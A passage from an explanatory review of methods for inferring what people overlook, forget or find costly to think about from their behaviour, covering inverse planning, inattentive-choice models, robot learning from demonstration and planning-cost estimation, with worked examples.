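The other assumption is that attention to an option never depends on the rest of the menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in a discussion paper of the same title, show that if attention could vary freely from menu to menu, the model would fit any behaviour. But in a resource-rational account attention should vary, because noticing another restaurant is worthwhile when the ones already in mind are poor. Some evidence supports the simpler assumption. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl cite a laboratory experiment by Aguiar and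 colleagues, who recorded choices from every possible menu and found them compatible with each option having an independent chance of being noticed.

### Who wakes up when the price rises?

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use the asymmetry from the roadworks example, with prices in place of minutes. A customer who always compared every insurance plan would respond to a $100 increase in the price of their own plan exactly as they would to a $100 cut in the price of all the others. An inattentive customer, who stays with last year's plan unless something prompts them to look around, may respond to the increase but never hear about the cut.

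In a hypothetical example, 20 per cent of customers are "awake" and compare plans, and half of those switch, so 10 per cent of all customers switch.

| Price change | Awake | Share of those who switch | Switch overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Rival plans cut by $100 | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Own plan up by $100 | 30% | 60% | 18% |

Customers who are awake care only about the difference in price, so they react identically to both changes. The ratio of 18 to 12 must therefore come from the number who woke up, which rose by half. The general version for small price changes is

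∂ log μ / ∂p₀ = (1 / s_j) × (∂s_j/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p_j)

where μ is the share of customers who are awake, s₀ and p₀ are the market share and price of the current plan, and s_j and p_j are those of a rival. With full attention, the two terms in the brackets are equal and the right-hand side is zero.

This gives the change in μ but not its level. To get the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everyone wakes up when the current plan becomes expensive enough, or that μ follows a particular curve. They also assume that the prices of at least some rival plans don't wake people up. A more general version of the model also lets customers who are awake overlook some plans.

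The researchers tested the method on 7,450 choices that 149 Yale students made among goods from the university bookstore. The screen showed only some of ten products each time, and expensive ones appeared more often. A standard model that assumed the students could see all ten gave a price coefficient of −0.05, which implies that they hardly minded high prices. Using only the choices, the new method estimated −0.16 or −0.20, depending on how the researchers fitted it. A model that also used data on which products were shown estimated −0.17. The new method also recovered how strongly price affected which products appeared (0.13 or 0.14, against a true value of 0.15).

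This is good evidence that choices alone can contain enough information. However, the researchers chose which products to display using the same rule their model assumes, so the test can't show that people's attention follows that rule.

They then studied Medicare Part D, which provides prescription drug insurance to older Americans. Of 79,286 people in 2008 and 2009, 93.7 per cent kept their plan from the previous year, although they had about 12 to choose from. If everyone compared every plan each year, switching this rarely would mean they found it as unpleasant as losing $1,224. Once the model allowed for inattention, the figure fell to $287. The model estimated that only 15 per cent of people considered any plan but their own, and that the average person considered 1.97 plans.

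So most of what looked like a strong attachment to the current plan was probably a failure to consider others. This matters a great deal for policies such as moving people automatically to the cheapest plan and letting them opt out. Nobody had tried this policy, but in simulations everybody immediately switches back under the full-attention model, while 96 per cent of those moved stay under the model with inattention. The average benefit across everyone in the second case is small, at $46. Moving only the 24 per cent of people who would save more than the estimated burden of switching would benefit each of them by about $479.

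These economic models separate indifference from the other two explanations, but they don't separate ignorance from inattention. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl explicitly use "awareness", "attention" and "consideration" as synonyms. The models may be adequate for estimating what people want, but not for deciding whether to send them a leaflet about plans they have never heard of or a reminder to look at the ones they know.

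### A robot that asks

A person teaching a robot may pass over an aspect of the task, just as an agent may pass over an option. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes passes at a distance. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

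The usual noisy-rational model has a single β for the whole task. Merker and colleagues give each feature i, such as distance from the laptop, a β of its own:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β_i × θ_i × φ_i(path))

Here φ_i measures the feature along the path, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how consistently they attend to it. If β_i is 0, the feature has no effect, whatever the value of θ_i. A person who cares deeply about the laptop but isn't attending to it (θ = 2, β = 0) therefore takes the same paths as one who is attending to it but doesn't care (θ = 0, β = 1).

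The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people usually keep a feature steady if they are controlling it. It compares each feature's variance with that in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or didn't matter, then picks the most probable set of neglected features from all the possible sets. It tells the person what it is uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it gives laptop distance a low β in the old ones and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

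In simulations, the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, then received up to five more. When one feature was neglected, the robot recovered the true reward faster by asking about the feature it suspected than by asking about random ones. Asking about suspected features still helped when two were neglected, though the size of the advantage varied. The advantage also remained when four irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork, were added and a language model filtered out features that a typical person wouldn't care about.

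Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for a demonstration without comment, showed what it would do before asking, or named the feature it was unsure about. The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths. It got worse by 0.018 with the plain request and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it would do.

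That gain depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without separate weights, the demonstrations given after an explanation made the reward worse by 0.017. With the same weights in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. Asking may therefore help mainly because the robot then knows what the person was attending to, and so how to interpret what they did. Participants didn't find the explanations less work. Five preferred them, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred the plain request.

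The question was also ambiguous. Some people who heard that the robot was unsure about distance to the laptop showed it a safe working distance, while others kept as far away as they could. As a result, participants' demonstrations varied more on the named feature than in the other conditions, even though participants were thinking about it. A robot that pooled demonstrations from several teachers could mistake this variation for neglect of the feature.

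The experiment couldn't test whether the robot can detect real indifference, because the researchers had told every participant that all four features mattered. In the full method, the language model handles much of that problem in advance by predicting what people typically care about, but its predictions will fail for anyone with unusual tastes. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version should ask the teacher whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations. A teacher who doesn't mind where the arm goes could then say so instead of inventing a preference to demonstrate.

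## Can an observer measure what an agent overlooks or forgets?

A robot that is unsure what its teacher was attending to can ask for another demonstration. Two recent methods are for observers who can't ask and have to infer what a person tends to miss from behaviour alone. One method deals with objects that an agent habitually overlooks, and the other with things it has seen and forgotten. Both make the problem easier by assuming that the observer already knows the agent's reward function. If a driver crosses a patch of ice, for example, the observer can rule out that the driver wanted to skid, and only has to decide whether the driver made a random error or didn't have the ice in mind.

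### Adding a bias to the value of noticing

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues start from value-guided construal, in which an agent keeps an object in mind if the improvement to its plan outweighs the effort. This explains attention as a response to the current task, but people also pay attention to some things out of habit. Someone who has driven for years in North Dakota may look out for ice by default, while someone from southern California may not.

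Banerjee and colleagues describe these habits with a set of weights. If C is the set of objects in the agent's construal in situation s, its bias is

H(s, C) = Σ λ_i × φ_i(s, C)

Here φ_i might be the number of ice patches in C, and λ_i is the agent's bias about ice. A positive λ_i makes the agent more likely to notice ice, and a negative one makes it more likely to overlook it. The agent draws its construal at the start of each drive, with probability

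P(C | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + H(s, C))

VOR is the value of representation, including a penalty of 1 for each object the agent keeps in mind. The formula adds the bias to VOR, so both are in the same units. If noticing an object is worth 10 points, a bias of −10 exactly cancels that advantage.

The agent then follows π_C, its best plan under that construal. The observer sees the drive but not the construal, and so adds up the probability of the drive over every construal the agent might have had:

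P(drive | λ) = Σ_C P(C | s₁) × Π_t π_C(a_t | s_t)

The estimate is the set of weights that makes the observed drives most probable. Suppose a driver crosses an ice patch, which drivers do 5 per cent of the time if they have noticed it and 90 per cent of the time if they haven't. If the driver's bias leads them to notice ice 80 per cent of the time, the probability of crossing is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22. If it leads them to notice ice only 20 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.73. A single crossing therefore favours the second bias by about 3 to 1.

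### Why high stakes hide a bias

Banerjee and colleagues first tried this on a small grid. The driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 or 2 points per move. Hitting a traffic cone loses 10 points, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the drive. Ice carries no penalty, but a car on ice slips sideways 40 per cent of the time and may hit something. They simulated 1,000 agents, each with biases about ice, cones and parked cars that lay between −50 and 50. Every agent drove five times in each of 25 layouts. The estimated biases matched the true ones well for ice and cones, but poorly for parked cars.

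Banerjee and colleagues explain that the value of noticing a parked car outweighs any bias against noticing it. A simplified calculation with their rewards shows how. Suppose an object blocks the direct route, and going round it takes 2 extra points. Noticing a cone is then worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 points, after the penalty of 1 for keeping it in mind. Noticing a parked car is worth about 197, because a crash loses 100 points and also the 100 for reaching the goal. The agent notices the object with probability

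1 / (1 + exp(−(value of noticing + λ)))

The last column below adds a parked car beside an ice patch instead of in the agent's way. If the agent would slip into the car one time in five, overlooking it loses 40 points on average, and noticing it is worth 37.

| Bias about this kind of object (λ) | Notices a cone in its path | Notices a parked car in its path | Notices a parked car beside ice |
|---|---|---|---|
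| 0 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| −7 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| −20 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| −40 | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| −50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When a parked car is directly in the way, an agent with a bias of −50 drives exactly like an agent with no bias, so the observer can't tell them apart however many such drives it sees. Each scene shows little more than whether the bias is strong enough to cancel the value of noticing the hazard. To measure a bias precisely, the observer needs scenes with many different stakes, including some where an oversight does only moderate harm. The danger of ice depends on what is next to it, so the stakes vary between layouts, which may be why the bias about ice was easy to recover.

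Missing a hidden bias hardly affects an observer's predictions of driving in similar scenes, because the bias doesn't change how the agent drives there. The mistake matters when the observer applies the estimate to a scene with lower stakes, such as the one with the car beside the ice.

This account also assumes that the agent's attention responds to the true stakes, even for objects it ends up ignoring. But real drivers sometimes hit parked cars. In the model, a driver who overlooked a parked car directly ahead would need a bias of nearly −200. A simpler explanation is that the driver hadn't looked, and so didn't know how much there was to gain by looking. Such mistakes are possible in the "just-in-time" model of Chen and colleagues, in which people add objects to a construal only when they run into them in imagination. If people plan that way, high stakes will prevent fewer oversights than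 the formula implies, and an observer may see some serious ones.

Some evidence suggests that human biases fade when people concentrate. Texas A&M Engineering's *why focus changes when it matters most* (2026) describes a study in which researchers compared thousands of ball and strike calls by Major League Baseball umpires with precise tracking of the ball. According to their model, umpires' attention differed when they faced high-status pitchers, and their biases almost disappeared when attention was high. An observer who saw only the high-attention calls would conclude that the umpires were unbiased. But the researchers also inferred attention from behaviour, so this isn't an independent check on the idea.

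### Could odd tastes explain the same driving?

An observer might leave attention out of the model and explain careless driving by unusual preferences instead. Banerjee and colleagues tested this in one grid layout, using 100 drives by an agent with a bias of −10 about ice and 10 about cones. They gave IRL the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars. IRL could add a bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between two cones. It also fit the amount of noise in the agent's choices, the rate of completely random moves and the discount rate.

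Even the best-fitting IRL agent drove more erratically than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original agent crossed the two ice patches between the cones about equally often, but the IRL agent crossed the first and largely avoided the second. An agent that hasn't noticed the ice treats both patches as ordinary road. The IRL agent accounts for the risk of slipping on either patch. A bonus can offset that risk, but the same bonus has to apply to both patches, and the risk presumably differs between them.

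A separate bonus for every square could probably reproduce these 100 drives, but it would predict badly elsewhere, because a driver who gets a bonus for crossing ice will seek it out, unlike one who hasn't noticed it. The experiment shows that IRL can fail in this way but not how often, since Banerjee and colleagues picked the layout to demonstrate the failure. Their own method fitted the drives best, but they had used it to generate the drives and included it only to show the best possible fit.

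### Twelve minutes of driving

For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in which the driver had to deal closely with other vehicles, for example by merging or giving way. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, while a neural network drove the car and could see only one other vehicle at a time. The simulated drivers had biases about how far a vehicle was from their own line of travel, how much its direction differed from theirs, and whether it was closing in.

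Each of 215 simulated drivers drove every scene eight times, with a freshly drawn construal each time. The method reliably recovered all three biases from each driver's 80 nine-second drives, which total 12 minutes. Banerjee and colleagues also tried 1.5 to 75 minutes of data and found that the estimates settled at about 12 minutes. Computing the values of 166 construals took an hour on one graphics processor. After that, estimating one driver's biases took three and a half minutes on a laptop.

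The figure of 12 minutes is encouraging, but it includes only moments when overlooking a vehicle could change what the driver did. An ordinary drive has few such moments, so an observer would probably need to watch for much longer. A human driver would also never face the same nine seconds eight times. And the simulated drivers kept one construal throughout each scene, whereas a person may look up halfway through and see the lorry.

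Banerjee and colleagues could not fit the method directly to the drivers in the recordings, because the dataset shows where the vehicles went but not what the drivers did with the controls. They call testing the method on human behaviour an important next step.

### Forgetting what one has seen

A driver may also see a cyclist in the mirror and have forgotten them by the next junction. *More Than Irrational*, by Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), models this kind of limit. Its agent keeps a record of what it has observed and done, and the record decays. At every step, the agent forms its beliefs from whatever is left:

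belief(state) = P(state | remembered observations and actions)

An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its previous belief whenever it sees something new. The forgetful agent must recompute its belief at each step from the observations it still remembers, because it may have lost some since the last step. Its belief can therefore change even when the world hasn't changed. It still chooses sensibly given what it believes, apart from some random error, so its bad decisions come mostly from bad beliefs.

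The test was a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the stem and can see only the squares around it. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent earns a reward for reaching the top arm marked with the same object. The reward is larger the sooner it arrives. At every step, the agent forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ, the decay rate.

Each simulated agent learned the best way to behave given its own memory decay rate, θ. The agent with perfect memory (θ = 0) took one step down, saw the object and went straight to the correct arm. The agent with θ = 0.4 looked at the object several times before leaving. The agent with θ = 0.7 set off, forgot, and went back to check. The agent with no memory (θ = 1) picked an arm at random without looking.

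The lingering helps the agent remember what it saw, even though it looks inefficient. With θ = 0.4, the agent still remembers a single sighting after three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. If it looks three times in a row before walking those three steps, the chance that it remembers at least one sighting is about 37 per cent. The agent must guess if it has forgotten, so the extra looks raise its chance of choosing the correct arm from 61 to 69 per cent.

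These precautions give the observer evidence of forgetfulness. An agent that has forgotten the ball knows there was something to remember and can go back, whereas a driver who never noticed the ice has no reason to look again. But the agent takes these precautions only if it knows how forgetful it is. A person who overrates their memory would glance at the ball once and walk confidently to the wrong arm half the time. None of the simulated agents behaves like that, so the observer could only assign this person the closest-fitting decay rate.

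### Tracking a belief and a decay rate together

The observer sees the maze and the agent's moves, but not what the agent remembers. The number of possible memories grows so quickly with each step that an exact calculation soon becomes impossible. Zhu, Katt and Kaski instead use nested particle filtering, which follows a limited number of guesses:

1. The observer starts with a set of candidate decay rates, and for each one a set of imagined memories.
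2. After each step, every imagined memory decays at random according to its candidate rate.
3. The observer works out what an agent with that memory would believe, and how likely it would be to make the move that the real agent made.
4. Memories that made the move likely gain weight, and so do the decay rates they belong to.

Suppose an agent has seen the ball, walked two steps towards the arms, and then turned back. Suppose agents turn back 90 per cent of the time if they have forgotten the ball and 1 per cent of the time if they haven't. If the decay rate θ is 0, every imagined memory still contains the ball, so turning back has a probability of 0.01. If θ is 0.7, about 91 per cent of the imagined memories no longer contain the ball, and the probability is about 0.82. Turning back is therefore about 82 times as likely at the higher decay rate. For θ = 0.7, the memories without the ball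 now have 99.9 per cent of the weight, so an agent with that decay rate has almost certainly forgotten the ball.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski ran this for 100 steps on agents with 11 decay rates from 0 to 1, five times for each rate. From its level after the first step, the average error in the estimated rate fell by 90 per cent after 45 steps and by 95 per cent after 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, which is two or three trips through the maze. By the end, the average error was below 0.01.

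When the true rate was 0.4, the observer for some time could not distinguish it from 0.6, because agents with those rates often make the same moves. Its final accuracy was also partly due to the set-up. The observer only had to choose among the same 11 rates that the agents could have, and it was given the exact way their memories decayed. A person's true rate could fall between two candidates, and their memory might not decay at a constant rate.

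Zhu, Katt and Kaski then built an assistant that uses these estimates. It learned to leave agents with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and tell those with almost no memory where to go. The hints usually came just before the agent had to choose an arm. The agents were simulated and always believed a reminder, so the experiment shows that the estimates are useful for choosing a form of help, but not that people would accept that help.

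### What would a test on people need?

In both projects, the researchers used the same model to create the agents and to interpret their behaviour. This is a sensible first check, because a method that can't recover the limits of agents that fit its assumptions is unlikely to work on people. But success shows only that behaviour would contain enough information to infer those limits if people worked as the model assumes.

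Evidence on human attention suggests that simple models of what agents overlook don't quite fit people. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that attention to one obstacle spreads to those nearby. An observer who assigns one weight to ice and another to cones would see a bias about ice in a driver who notices ice mainly when it lies beside a traffic cone. Zhu, Katt and Kaski likewise acknowledge that their simple account of forgetting is probably inadequate for realistic agents.

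A test on people would therefore need a measure of what they noticed or remembered that was not used in the estimate, such as their gaze or their answers to questions afterwards. Both methods assume the reward is known, so researchers would also have to pay participants by a fixed rule and make sure they cared about the payment. A model with the estimated limits should also predict behaviour in new scenes better than a model with only noise.

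How well an observer can measure these limits also depends on the task. Dubey and colleagues simulated people who click to reveal rewards in a branching tree. Each simulated person planned one, two or three steps ahead and remembered the last two or five values revealed. In trees with two levels, an observer identified the right one of these six combinations 17 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In trees with five levels, the observer was right 88 per cent of the time.

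In the smallest tree, the observer correctly identified agents with the shortest horizon and the smaller memory 100 per cent of the time, even though behaviour there contained almost no information. An observer who always gave that answer would get the same score for these agents and be wrong about the other five kinds. Researchers who tested only people with similar limits could easily mistake this for success. Dubey and colleagues, however, take the perfect score as a sign that small tasks can identify simple strategies.

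Some work does estimate hidden limits in people. For *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 41 people in a driving simulator built around a real car's cockpit. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while the participants watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read. It then warned them of roadworks, and they had 4 to 10 seconds to take over and change lanes. Each person did this 32 times, giving 1,312 takeovers.

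The model driver sees distances imprecisely, dislikes objects that approach fast, and reacts after a delay. A particle filter re-estimated these limits continually from the last half-second of driving, and the model used them to predict the next three seconds. Sun and colleagues tested it on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision:

| Model | Warned at least 0.5 seconds ahead | At least 1 second | At least 2 seconds |
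|---|---|---|---|
| Limits re-estimated during the takeover | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| "Rational" driver without these limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Every vehicle keeps its speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

This is a large advantage on real human behaviour, but every takeover in the comparison ended in a collision, so a model that warned constantly would have scored 100 per cent. The "rational" driver model also had fixed settings, while the other model kept adjusting to the person, so some of the advantage may come from the adjusting rather than from the limits. A fairer comparison would use a rational driver model whose noise level the observer re-estimated just as often.

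Sun and colleagues checked their estimates against eye tracking. On average, more than three-quarters of the periods in which the model inferred unusually poor perception overlapped with a period of unusual eye movements. But even a brief overlap counted, and they classed at least 35 per cent of the recording as unusual, so many of these matches could be due to chance. About half of the periods of unusual eye movements did not overlap with any period of inferred poor perception.

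*Inferring Hidden Attentional States in Driving* (2026) studied 18 people in another simulator. It used their glances, speed and pupil size to infer when they were distracted and how much each driver valued a secondary task compared with safe driving. It detected distraction better than the common rule that counts any glance away from the road longer than two seconds as distraction. Some drivers were very cautious, while others gave the secondary task more weight even when highly distracted. Because the estimates were based partly on glances, glance data can't be used to check them independently.

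Researchers can also compare estimates with questionnaire answers. Kim and colleagues compared estimates of planning depth with scores on anxiety and impulsivity scales in groups of 52 and 47 people, though they caution that the correlations are group-level and come from convenience samples. Such a correlation can be evidence that an estimate reflects something lasting about a person, but it can't show whether that person saw a particular patch of ice.

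These projects measure imprecise perception, distraction and planning depth, but they don't show whether an observer can measure a human driver's bias about a kind of object or a person's rate of forgetting. The grid task would be a practical way to test this. Paid participants could drive through layouts where overlooking a parked car loses between 5 and 200 points, then say which objects had been there. If they overlooked fewer cars as the penalty rose, until they overlooked none, that would support the way the model weighs a bias against the value of noticing. If they kept missing cars even when the penalty was high, an observer using the model would have to infer a very large bias from what may have been an ordinary failure to look.

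## Can an observer measure how costly thinking is for an agent?

In the example of the two shops, a thinking cost of 6.5 made puzzling choices look sensible. Different choices would have led to a different figure. Critics of resource-rational analysis object that a modeller can always find some cost of thinking that makes a bad plan look like the best available. If they are right, an observer who chooses the cost this way could attribute almost any goal to the agent.

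### The objection

As Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge, infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. They narrow the choice by assuming that people use their limited resources well, but this helps only if the modeller has some independent reason to believe in those limits. Suppose people give too little weight to the probabilities an experimenter tells them. Their minds might register the probabilities in a distorted form and then make the best decision possible, or register them fairly accurately and then apply a poor rule. Both models can fit the same decisions. To support the first, a researcher would have to measure the distortion separately for each person and then predict the decisions without adjusting anything, which few studies do.

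Defenders of the method reply that they use optimality to generate hypotheses, not to prove that people are rational. They add that a single bad decision doesn't refute resource rationality, because a mental habit has to work well only on average across the situations it is adapted to. Both replies are fair, but the second makes the theory harder to test, since nobody has a list of those situations.

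The replies also help a psychologist more than an observer, because a psychologist can get good ideas for experiments from a model that has the wrong cost of thinking, while an observer needs the right cost to infer which shop somebody prefers. The observer could try to estimate the cost from behaviour that reveals more of the thinking, or look for choices that no cost of thinking could explain.

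### Putting a price on each click

Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020) took the first approach in *Measuring the costs of planning*. They used Bayesian IRL, which usually infers rewards, to estimate how costly people found each step of planning in a task whose rewards were already known. They reported that a higher cost of considering future outcomes may go with "present bias", the neglect of long-term consequences, and with acting without planning at all. An observer could easily mistake either for not caring about the future.

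Felso (2024) turned this into a full method in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs*. It uses the spider-web game, where each click reveals a hidden reward. Here, the first circle on a route hides a gain or loss of 2 or 4 points, the second 4 or 8, and the third 24 or 48. Each click has a 1-point fee. The outer circles matter most, so a good planner clicks them first.

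People may find clicking costly in ways that go beyond the fee. Felso's model includes five such costs, each with its own weight:

| Cost | What the model charges for a click |
|---|---|
| Depth | 1 for an inner circle, 2 for a middle one, 3 for an outer one |
| Effort | 1 for any circle |
| Distance | How far the circle is from the previous click |
| Non-forward search | 1 if the person hasn't yet revealed the circle before it |
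| Non-backward search | 1 if the person hasn't yet revealed a circle after it (outer circles are exempt) |

The model multiplies each charge by its weight and adds up the results. The value of a click is how much it would improve the choice of route if the person had to choose immediately afterwards, minus these costs. The chance of a click then follows the Boltzmann formula:

P(click) ∝ exp(value of click / τ)

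Here τ replaces 1/β, so a high τ means erratic clicking. Felso tried six values between 0 and 10 for each weight and four values of τ, which makes 31,104 combinations. The estimate for each person is the combination that makes their clicks most probable.

The first click of a round shows what the depth weight does. Before any click, every route has an expected value of 0. If an outer circle turns out to hide a gain, the person takes that route, and otherwise they go another way. Clicking it is therefore worth ¼ × 24 + ¼ × 48 = 18 points. The same calculation gives 3 points for a middle circle and 1.5 for an inner one. After the fee and the depth cost, the values are:

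| Depth weight | Inner circle | Middle circle | Outer circle | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 17 | Click an outer circle |
| 2.5 | −2 | −3 | 9.5 | Click an outer circle |
| 5 | −4.5 | −8 | 2 | Click an outer circle |
| 7.5 | −7 | −13 | −5.5 | Don't click |

Raising the depth weight alone makes outer circles less attractive until, at a weight of about 5.7, the person does best not to click at all. It never makes an inner circle the best place to start. If the person clicks somewhat erratically, a higher weight makes inner clicks more common relative to outer ones. With τ at 10, the person is about a fifth as likely to click a given inner circle as a given outer one when the weight is 0, and about half as likely when it is 5.

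This partly answers the objection. No depth weight would fit somebody who reliably started with the inner circles, so this cost can't explain every choice. But a model with more costs rules out less, and a high τ can account for whatever the costs don't explain.

### Did the costs describe real people?

In Felso's first experiment, 122 people played 40 rounds each. Felso fitted the models to the last 20 rounds, by which time most people had settled on one or two strategies. The full model was compared with 32 alternatives: a model for every smaller subset of the five costs, and a model of purely random clicking. By the Bayesian information criterion, the full model described the group decisively better than any other. It also fit best in data from 116 other people, for whom the largest rewards were at the start of each route or were equally large everywhere.

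The result was very different when Felso allowed each person to have a different model. The model with only a distance cost best described about 23 of the 122 people, and the model with only an effort cost best described about 20. The expected number of people best described by the full model was 0.03. The full model probably fits the group well because people have different costs and it includes them all, so its fit to the group is not good evidence that any one person has all five costs.

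The estimates also changed with the rewards. The weight for non-backward search, which encourages people to work back from the end of a route, averaged 4.3 when the largest rewards lay at the end but only 1.2 when they lay at the start. If this weight measured how people find it easiest to think, it should have been similar in both groups. Instead, it seems to partly reflect the strategy that suited each web. This makes it harder for an observer to apply the estimate to a new task, and it is the sort of flexibility the critics complain about.

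An observer would also want to know whether people click short-sightedly because thinking is costly or because they prefer early rewards. Felso tried adding impatience and a dislike of risk to the model. The new model scored better on the information criterion, but its simulated clicks didn't match what people did, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

Felso then simulated 122 people with known weights to see whether the method could recover them. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.88 for distance, 0.77 for depth and 0.54 for effort. The method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, but they were often wide. For non-backward search, they typically covered 8 points on a scale of 10. The method can distinguish a very low weight from a very high one, but it can't reliably distinguish 2 from 4.

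The method was worse at identifying which costs a simulated person had. When the full model fitted best, the data were almost equally likely to have come from any of the three leading models. Depth and distance are especially hard to separate because the outer circles are also further away on the screen, so someone who dislikes moving the mouse can look like someone who dislikes thinking ahead. Felso suggests rearranging the circles or letting people ask for them aloud.

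### Changing the cost on purpose

A more direct way to answer the critics is to change the cost of planning and see whether the estimate follows. Felso had 335 people play a version of the game in which they had to wait after every click:

wait in seconds = D × depth + E

Each person had a D of 0, 2, 5 or 10 and an E of 2, 5 or 10. Someone with a D of 5 and an E of 2 waited 7 seconds after clicking an inner circle, 12 after a middle one and 17 after an outer one. Everyone also played 15 rounds without waits, which showed how they normally planned.

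For D, people's planning changed much as the theory predicts. Outer circles received 57 per cent of clicks with waits and 75 per cent without, and people with a higher D clicked there less. The average estimated depth weight rose from 1.07 to 1.61. The result for E was less clear. The waits cut the number of clicks per round from 3.6 to 1.7, but people with a high E clicked about as often as people with a low one. Because behaviour hardly depended on E, no method could have recovered E from it.

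Felso reports that the method reliably recovered the depth cost for around 70 per cent of people. More exactly, it classified each person's D as high or low with a balanced accuracy of 70 per cent, where guessing would score 50. For E, the score was 51 per cent. The method also had help that an ordinary observer would lack, because Felso combined each person's estimates from the rounds with and without waits using a formula fitted to participants whose D was known.

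The method was poor at estimating D itself. Its estimates explained 13 per cent of the variation, and when Felso tested it on new people, the typical error was 3.97. If the four groups were equally large, guessing the average of 4.25 every time would give a typical error of about 3.8.

Still, this is the best evidence in Felso's work against the objection. The estimated cost rose when a longer delay made looking ahead more costly, which we would have no reason to expect if the estimate merely excused bad planning. But anyone could time that delay with a watch, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can measure the mental effort of imagining a distant outcome.

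If the weights reflect a lasting feature of how a person plans, they should predict something outside the game. Felso gave 710 people the game and a set of questionnaires about planning, impulsivity, regret, life satisfaction and psychiatric symptoms, along with a test of reasoning. Adding the weights to age, gender and an intelligence test did not significantly improve predictions of any of the 15 scores. The study had a 97 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size Felso had planned for, so it probably didn't miss a large one.

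The weights came closest on the reasoning test, which consists of questions with tempting wrong answers. Counting a person's clicks at each depth did about as well on that test with fewer numbers, and the result for the counts was statistically significant. The theory of costs therefore added nothing useful beyond the click counts.

Felso points out that questionnaires are imperfect and that nobody knows whether a person would have the same weights a day later. The weights may describe how people approached this particular game. Until weights estimated in one task predict behaviour in another, critics can reasonably doubt that they measure how hard a person finds thinking.

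### Paying for attention

Economists have instead asked whether any cost of thinking could explain an agent's choices. They use rational inattention, a theory Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. In this theory, the agent doesn't know the state of the world but can learn about it. More precise information is more costly, so the agent chooses how much to learn, then takes the best action given what it has learned.

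Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the current form of the theory. The agent chooses B to maximise

Σ_y max_a [Σ_x π(x) × B(y | x) × r(x, a)] − K(B)

π(x) is the probability of state x before the agent looks, and r(x, a) is the reward for action a in that state. B(y | x) is the probability of receiving signal y when the state is x, so B describes the agent's attention. The first part of the formula is the expected reward if the agent takes the best action after each signal, and K(B) is the cost of the information.

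A common choice for K is a price λ multiplied by the mutual information between state and action:

K = λ × Σ p(x, a) × ln[p(x, a) / (p(x) × p(a))], summing over every state and action

Mutual information measures how much the action depends on the state. It is zero for an agent that takes the same action in every state.

Suppose a factory inspector accepts or rejects parts, half of which are faulty. A correct decision earns s points and a wrong one earns nothing. If the inspector is right with probability q for both kinds of part, the mutual information is ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The table shows the cost of attention when λ is 2, and what the inspector has left after paying it:

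| Accuracy (q) | Cost of attention | Net points when s = 2 | Net points when s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 73% | 0.22 | 1.24 | 2.70 |
| 88% | 0.66 | 1.11 | 2.87 |
| 99% | 1.27 | 0.71 | 2.69 |

The inspector does best to be right 73 per cent of the time when 2 points are at stake and 88 per cent when 4 are. In general, the best accuracy is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−s / λ))

This is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1/λ. In this example, an observer who assumes the agent makes random errors predicts exactly the same choices as one who assumes attention takes effort.

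The two models disagree when one state is more common. Suppose nine in ten parts are sound and s is 2. An inattentive inspector now does best to accept every part without looking, which earns 1.8 points per part. Perfect inspection would earn only 1.35 after subtracting the cost of attention. A noisy-rational inspector with the same β, who can see which parts are faulty but makes random errors, would still reject 27 per cent of the sound ones. An observer who assumed random errors might conclude that the first inspector doesn't mind faulty parts.

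### Choices that no cost can explain

Caplin and Dean showed in 2015 that a cost of attention can explain an agent's choices only if those choices meet two conditions. To test both, the observer needs to know the state and the action each time, but not what the agent noticed. The agent must also face at least two environments with different rewards.

The first condition is "no improving action switches". For every action a that the agent takes and every alternative b,

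Σ_x p(x | a) × [r(x, a) − r(x, b)] ≥ 0

In other words, the agent could not have done better on average by taking b every time it took a. An inspector who is right only 40 per cent of the time fails this condition, because reversing every decision would make them right 60 per cent of the time.

The second is "no improving attention cycles". For two environments, it requires that

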